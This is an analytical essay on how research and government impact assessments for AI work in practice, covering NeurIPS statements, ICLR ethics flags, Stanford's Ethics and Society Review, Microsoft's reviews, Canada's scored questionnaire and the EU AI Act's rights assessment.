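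An hour may be enough to write an impact statement for a paper about a mathematical proof, but not for one about a model that ranks job applicants. Researchers would already have finished their work on the model by the time they wrote the statement. They could have met the requirement by writing that the model would make recruitment more efficient and that, like any model, it might reflect biases in its data, without finding out which applicants it ranked too low.

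Many authors did not know what the conference wanted. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the official guidance was limited, and cite research in which authors were confused about how anyone would assess the statements. Some may have been thinking of grant applications, since the US National Science Foundation also judges proposals on their "broader impacts", by which it mainly means benefits. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, point out that such wording gives applicants little incentive to mention harm.

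Three-quarters of theory papers included a statement, although their authors could easily have opted out. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. The requirement may have encouraged them to write it, or they may have planned to anyway.

In 2021 the conference's new chairs dropped the separate section. They had surveyed authors and concluded that researchers wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. They introduced a checklist on good research practice, with one question about whether the authors had discussed potential negative impacts on society. This discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page, but authors could use it for more results instead.

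The checklist made it clearer that authors should discuss harm, but gave them less reason to discuss it at length. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the 2020 process in many ways "incentivised minimal engagement", and the checklist did much the same. Neither required authors to change their research.

### What authors changed after an ethics flag

Reviewers at several conferences can now flag a paper that raises an ethical concern. A flag gives authors a stronger reason to respond than an impact statement does, because the reviewer who raised it also scores the paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether flags change the research itself. The study used ICLR, another large machine learning conference, because it publishes reviews even of rejected papers.

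The researchers found 2,498 flagged submissions, 1,857 of which were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and compared the parts the reviewer had criticised.

| Change in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harm | 153 | 34% |
| The methods or procedures the reviewer had criticised | 76 | 17% |

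For the 76 papers in the last group, authors had made changes such as removing personal identifiers, obtaining consent or adding safety tests, though some may have done so for other reasons.

Nishi and colleagues also read the complete reviews of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. If the paper went to another conference, its new reviewers might never learn of the concern. The researchers invited 25 authors to be interviewed, and only three agreed. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers".

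These results probably understate the effect of flags, because they leave out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag and those whose papers the conference accepted after they dealt with the concern. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers on condition that their authors made changes, and rejected one on ethical grounds. The researchers also did not compare ethical concerns with technical ones, which authors may likewise ignore after a rejection.

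Authors may have changed so little because the reviewers had lost their influence, or because it was too late to fix the problems. Someone who has already collected data without consent cannot correct that by rewriting a paragraph. Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences review ethics before the main experiments and require authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit.

### Stanford's review before funding

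Since 2020, applicants for grants from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, Stanford HAI, have had to submit a statement about the risks their project poses to society. The institute does not release the money until applicants have completed the Ethics and Society Review.

American universities already have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but under federal rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. A project to build a surveillance tool from public data might therefore need no ethical approval. The new review was meant to cover such projects.

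*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes a review process in which applicants first identify the main risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them. The organisers added this second part after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

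At least two professors read each proposal that the institute wants to fund, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The most worrying cases go to the whole panel, which has included philosophers, sociologists and doctors as well as computer scientists. The panel can approve a proposal, send it back with questions or, as a last resort, recommend against funding it. The institute makes the final decision.

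One team proposed a device to detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that an oppressive employer could use it to monitor staff, but wrote only that they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked which features of the design would protect workers. The team's reply covered data safety during the research but not what a company might later do with the technology. After further discussion, the researchers promised to explain the device's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

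The exchange made the researchers think about what would happen outside their laboratory. But an employer who wants to monitor staff can read the papers and leave out the protections. The panel judged the promise sufficient for the level of risk. That is reasonable for a small research grant, but the same promise would be a much weaker safeguard for a finished product.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It returned all 6 large ones and 10 of the 35 smaller ones to the researchers for a response, and eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects later answered a survey, and 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project, rising to 67% among those whose proposals the panel had returned. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again.

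With so few answers, the 58% is very uncertain. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. People who ignored the review may also have ignored the survey. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects that did not reply, the share would fall to about 38%.

A larger problem is that the researchers judged their own behaviour. Someone who has spent hours on an ethics review may prefer to think it made a difference, and "influenced" could mean a new method or an extra sentence. Bernstein and colleagues, who include the review's organisers, acknowledge that they did not know what the researchers thought or did about ethics beforehand. Some researchers had applied to the programme because it included the review. A stronger study would compare each project's original plan with what the team did, and include similar projects that had no review.

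By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and making inequality worse in 60%. These figures reflect what the applicants and panels noticed, but don't measure whether the projects became less harmful.

In a later, more encouraging case, a team planned a model to predict whether new chemicals were toxic and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The team offered to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel wanted more. The researchers then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing advice inadequate and voluntarily returned to the panel. The organisers then began to develop guidance on misuse of AI in biomedicine. The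 review led the researchers to do more than it required, which is the opposite of what critics of separate review would expect.

The review still operates. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists the review's recommendations among the criteria for funding projects, so applicants who write a poor statement could now miss out on a grant as well as lose some time.

### Microsoft's assessments and the team it closed

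Companies can withhold a release until an assessment is done, just as Stanford withholds a grant. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* (2026) describes this process for the company's internal projects. During design, the engineering team registers its system in a central tool and names a responsible AI champion, similar to a security champion, to review it. Before launch, the team writes a more thorough assessment that covers the data, the possible harms and what the team has done about them. The Office of Responsible AI, a central group that writes the company's rules, joins security, privacy and other specialists in reviewing systems that use generative AI or have a sensitive use.

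Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists three reasons for treating a use as sensitive: the system may have an important effect on someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A model that ranks job applicants would qualify under the first. The team would have to notify the central office, even if the model was accurate and the customer wanted to buy it.

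Microsoft's assessment also includes guidance on foreseeable uses for which the team has not designed or tested the system, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The developers of the hiring model might write that nobody should use it to choose whom to dismiss, which would at least warn customers.

From July 2025 to June 2026, the company supported more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features. The sensitive uses team has processed over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so about a quarter of them came in the latest year. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers.

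With 250 working days in a year, these numbers come to about 10 generative AI reviews and nearly 2 sensitive use reviews a day, which is a lot for a company to examine carefully. Microsoft manages this partly by having employees answer a small set of factual questions, which software uses to assign the requirements that apply. As with Meta's questionnaire, a team that misjudges its product may get the wrong requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to catch such mistakes, and specialists still review the cases that the rules classify as sensitive.

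The totals give the number of reviews, but not how many products changed because of them. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. Outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are without knowing how often Microsoft turns projects down and how often a team has to redesign its product.

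Earlier in 2023, as part of a cut of 10,000 jobs, Microsoft laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles to their designs. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that, according to current and former employees, this left Microsoft without a dedicated team to connect its principles closely to product design, just as it was bringing AI tools to a mass market. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said its overall investment in this work was increasing.

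The office and the team did different jobs. If Microsoft's rules require the hiring model to treat applicants fairly, the office can reject an assessment that has no evidence of this. A designer from Ethics and Society could have asked the developers months earlier why the model predicted past hiring decisions at all.

Microsoft defended the layoff by pointing to team members who had moved into product teams. Microsoft's champions now do part of the same work, and one of them told the company that the new tool brings champions into the design phase. We can't tell from the growth in reviews whether Microsoft replaced the help it lost in the layoff, because a company could review more products while giving each one less help.

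### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what it has done to reduce risk, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool takes 15% off its risk score.

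The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV anything higher. Systems at higher levels need more human involvement and stricter peer review.

Suppose a department builds a system to sort applications for a disability benefit, and the department's answers on risk add up to 90 points. The threshold for the discount is 61.6 points, so a single point could change the result.

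| | 61 points for reducing risk | 62 points for reducing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Risk score before any discount | 90 | 90 |
| Discount | None | 13.5 |
| Final score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of 169 | 53% | 45% |
| Level | III | II |

In an older version of the tool, a department could earn one point for keeping a log of when staff overrode the system. Such a log is useful, but it does not make a wrong decision about a disabled person any less serious. Any scoring system with fixed levels will have borderline cases, and in those cases the department filling in the form has a reason to look for one more point.

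A worse problem is that, under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about precautions, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm. But for questions about risk, the lowest score normally means the least danger, so a department that has not investigated a risk can get the same score as one that has ruled it out.

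Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed using the older version of the form, is a good example of what departments write. The department had a backlog of employment insurance claims to recalculate. It trained a model to predict whether each claimant's benefit would rise, fall or stay the same, so it could close the claims with no expected change and let staff concentrate on the rest.

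The system scored 30 points for risk on the form, which put it at Level I. At that level, the department needed no peer review or special approval to operate it. The department had answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, although many people who claim employment insurance have just lost their jobs. It rated the system's likely effect on clients' finances as little or none, but acknowledged that the worst error would be closing the claim of someone entitled to more money.

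Six of the written answers were the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including the one that was supposed to explain why the system would have little effect on people's rights and freedoms. A reviewer would probably have sent that answer back, but the low score meant nobody had to review it.

The system may still have been a good idea. Staff checked random samples of the claims that the model predicted would stay the same, and recalculated a claim if the claimant asked about it. But if the department closed 100,000 claims and 2% belonged to people who were owed more, 2,000 people would be underpaid, and most would have no reason to ask.

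Canada's rules for impact assessments include two useful requirements that many company reviews lack. A government department must complete the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, and must update it when the system's functions or scope change. It must also publish the final version, so outsiders can read it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how the immigration agency's algorithms affect his clients. A lawyer defending a client may read an assessment more critically than a colleague in the same department would.

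### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

The European Union's AI Act also requires impact assessments, but from some organisations that use AI systems rather than from those that build them. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe whom it will affect, what harm it could do and how people will oversee it. They must then notify the market surveillance authority.

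A public hospital that bought the hiring model would therefore have to write an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not, even though the Act classes hiring as a high-risk use. The developer would have separate duties, such as managing the model's risks and documenting how it works.

It makes sense to ask the hospital to do the assessment because it knows who applies for its jobs and sets the rank below which recruiters stop reading. But it probably does not know how the developer trained the model or which groups the developer left out of its tests. The assessment will be much better if the hospital can get this information, and could be little more than guesswork if the developer does not help.

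Nobody can yet say how well this works, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the date to 2 December 2027.

The EU kept the impact assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). But organisations will be able to refer to the assessments they already write under data protection law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, worries that organisations could use this as a shortcut. For example, a hospital that uses a model to screen applications might have a careful document on who can see them and how long it keeps them, and might refer to that document instead of examining whether the model turns away capable women. Cross-references also save staff from writing the same thing twice,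 so whether they do harm will depend on whether the authorities check for what the assessments leave out.

### Timing, readers and consequences

An impact statement seems to make a difference only if developers write it while they can still change the design, someone who understands the subject reads it, and the developers face consequences if it is poor.

| Practice | When people write | Who reads it | What a poor answer can cost |
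|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS statement, 2020 | After the research | The paper's reviewers, then anyone | Usually nothing |
| Stanford's review | Before funding | Professors from several fields | Delay or the grant |
| Microsoft's assessment | Briefly during design, fully before release | A champion, and specialists for some cases | Delay or the release |
| Canada's assessment | At the start of design and before use | The public, and peer reviewers at higher levels | Little at Level I |
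| EU assessment, from December 2027 | Before first use | The supervising authority | Unclear until the rules apply |

The closest test of the value of an informed reader comes from EU research grants, where applicants list the ethical issues in their own proposals and independent experts then check them. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, compared the two lists for 4,936 proposals. The experts found 18,283 issues, more than twice the applicants' 8,002. In physical sciences and engineering, they found more than three times as many as the applicants.

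The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Buljan and colleagues left out the proposals that the experts had cleared or that raised no issues. Many of the issues also concerned rules that experts know better than most scientists do, such as those on personal data and work outside the EU. The comparison is still good evidence that self-assessment misses issues that a trained reader finds. But finding issues is only the first of the four outcomes by which a checklist can be judged, and the researchers did not follow the projects to see whether the experts' extra findings prevented any harm.

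The evidence on consequences is weaker. Nishi and colleagues found that some authors made concessions while a reviewer could affect their score and dropped them later, which suggests that the threat of a bad score changed what they wrote much more than what they did. Stanford's early applicants played down the risks they named, which suggests that people with money at stake may try to improve their answers instead of their projects. Consequences are therefore likely to help only if the reader checks the project's design as well as the text.

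No study here tests timing separately. Stanford's review came early, but it also had expert readers and control over funding, so the survey could not show which of these influenced the researchers. Changes are easier to make early, but a team also knows less about its system then and may miss a harm that becomes obvious in testing.

Canada could provide some evidence with little extra work. Its departments already complete the assessment twice but are required to publish only the final version. If they published both and explained what they had changed in the system and why, researchers could see which problems departments found early enough to fix and which they first recorded just before launch.
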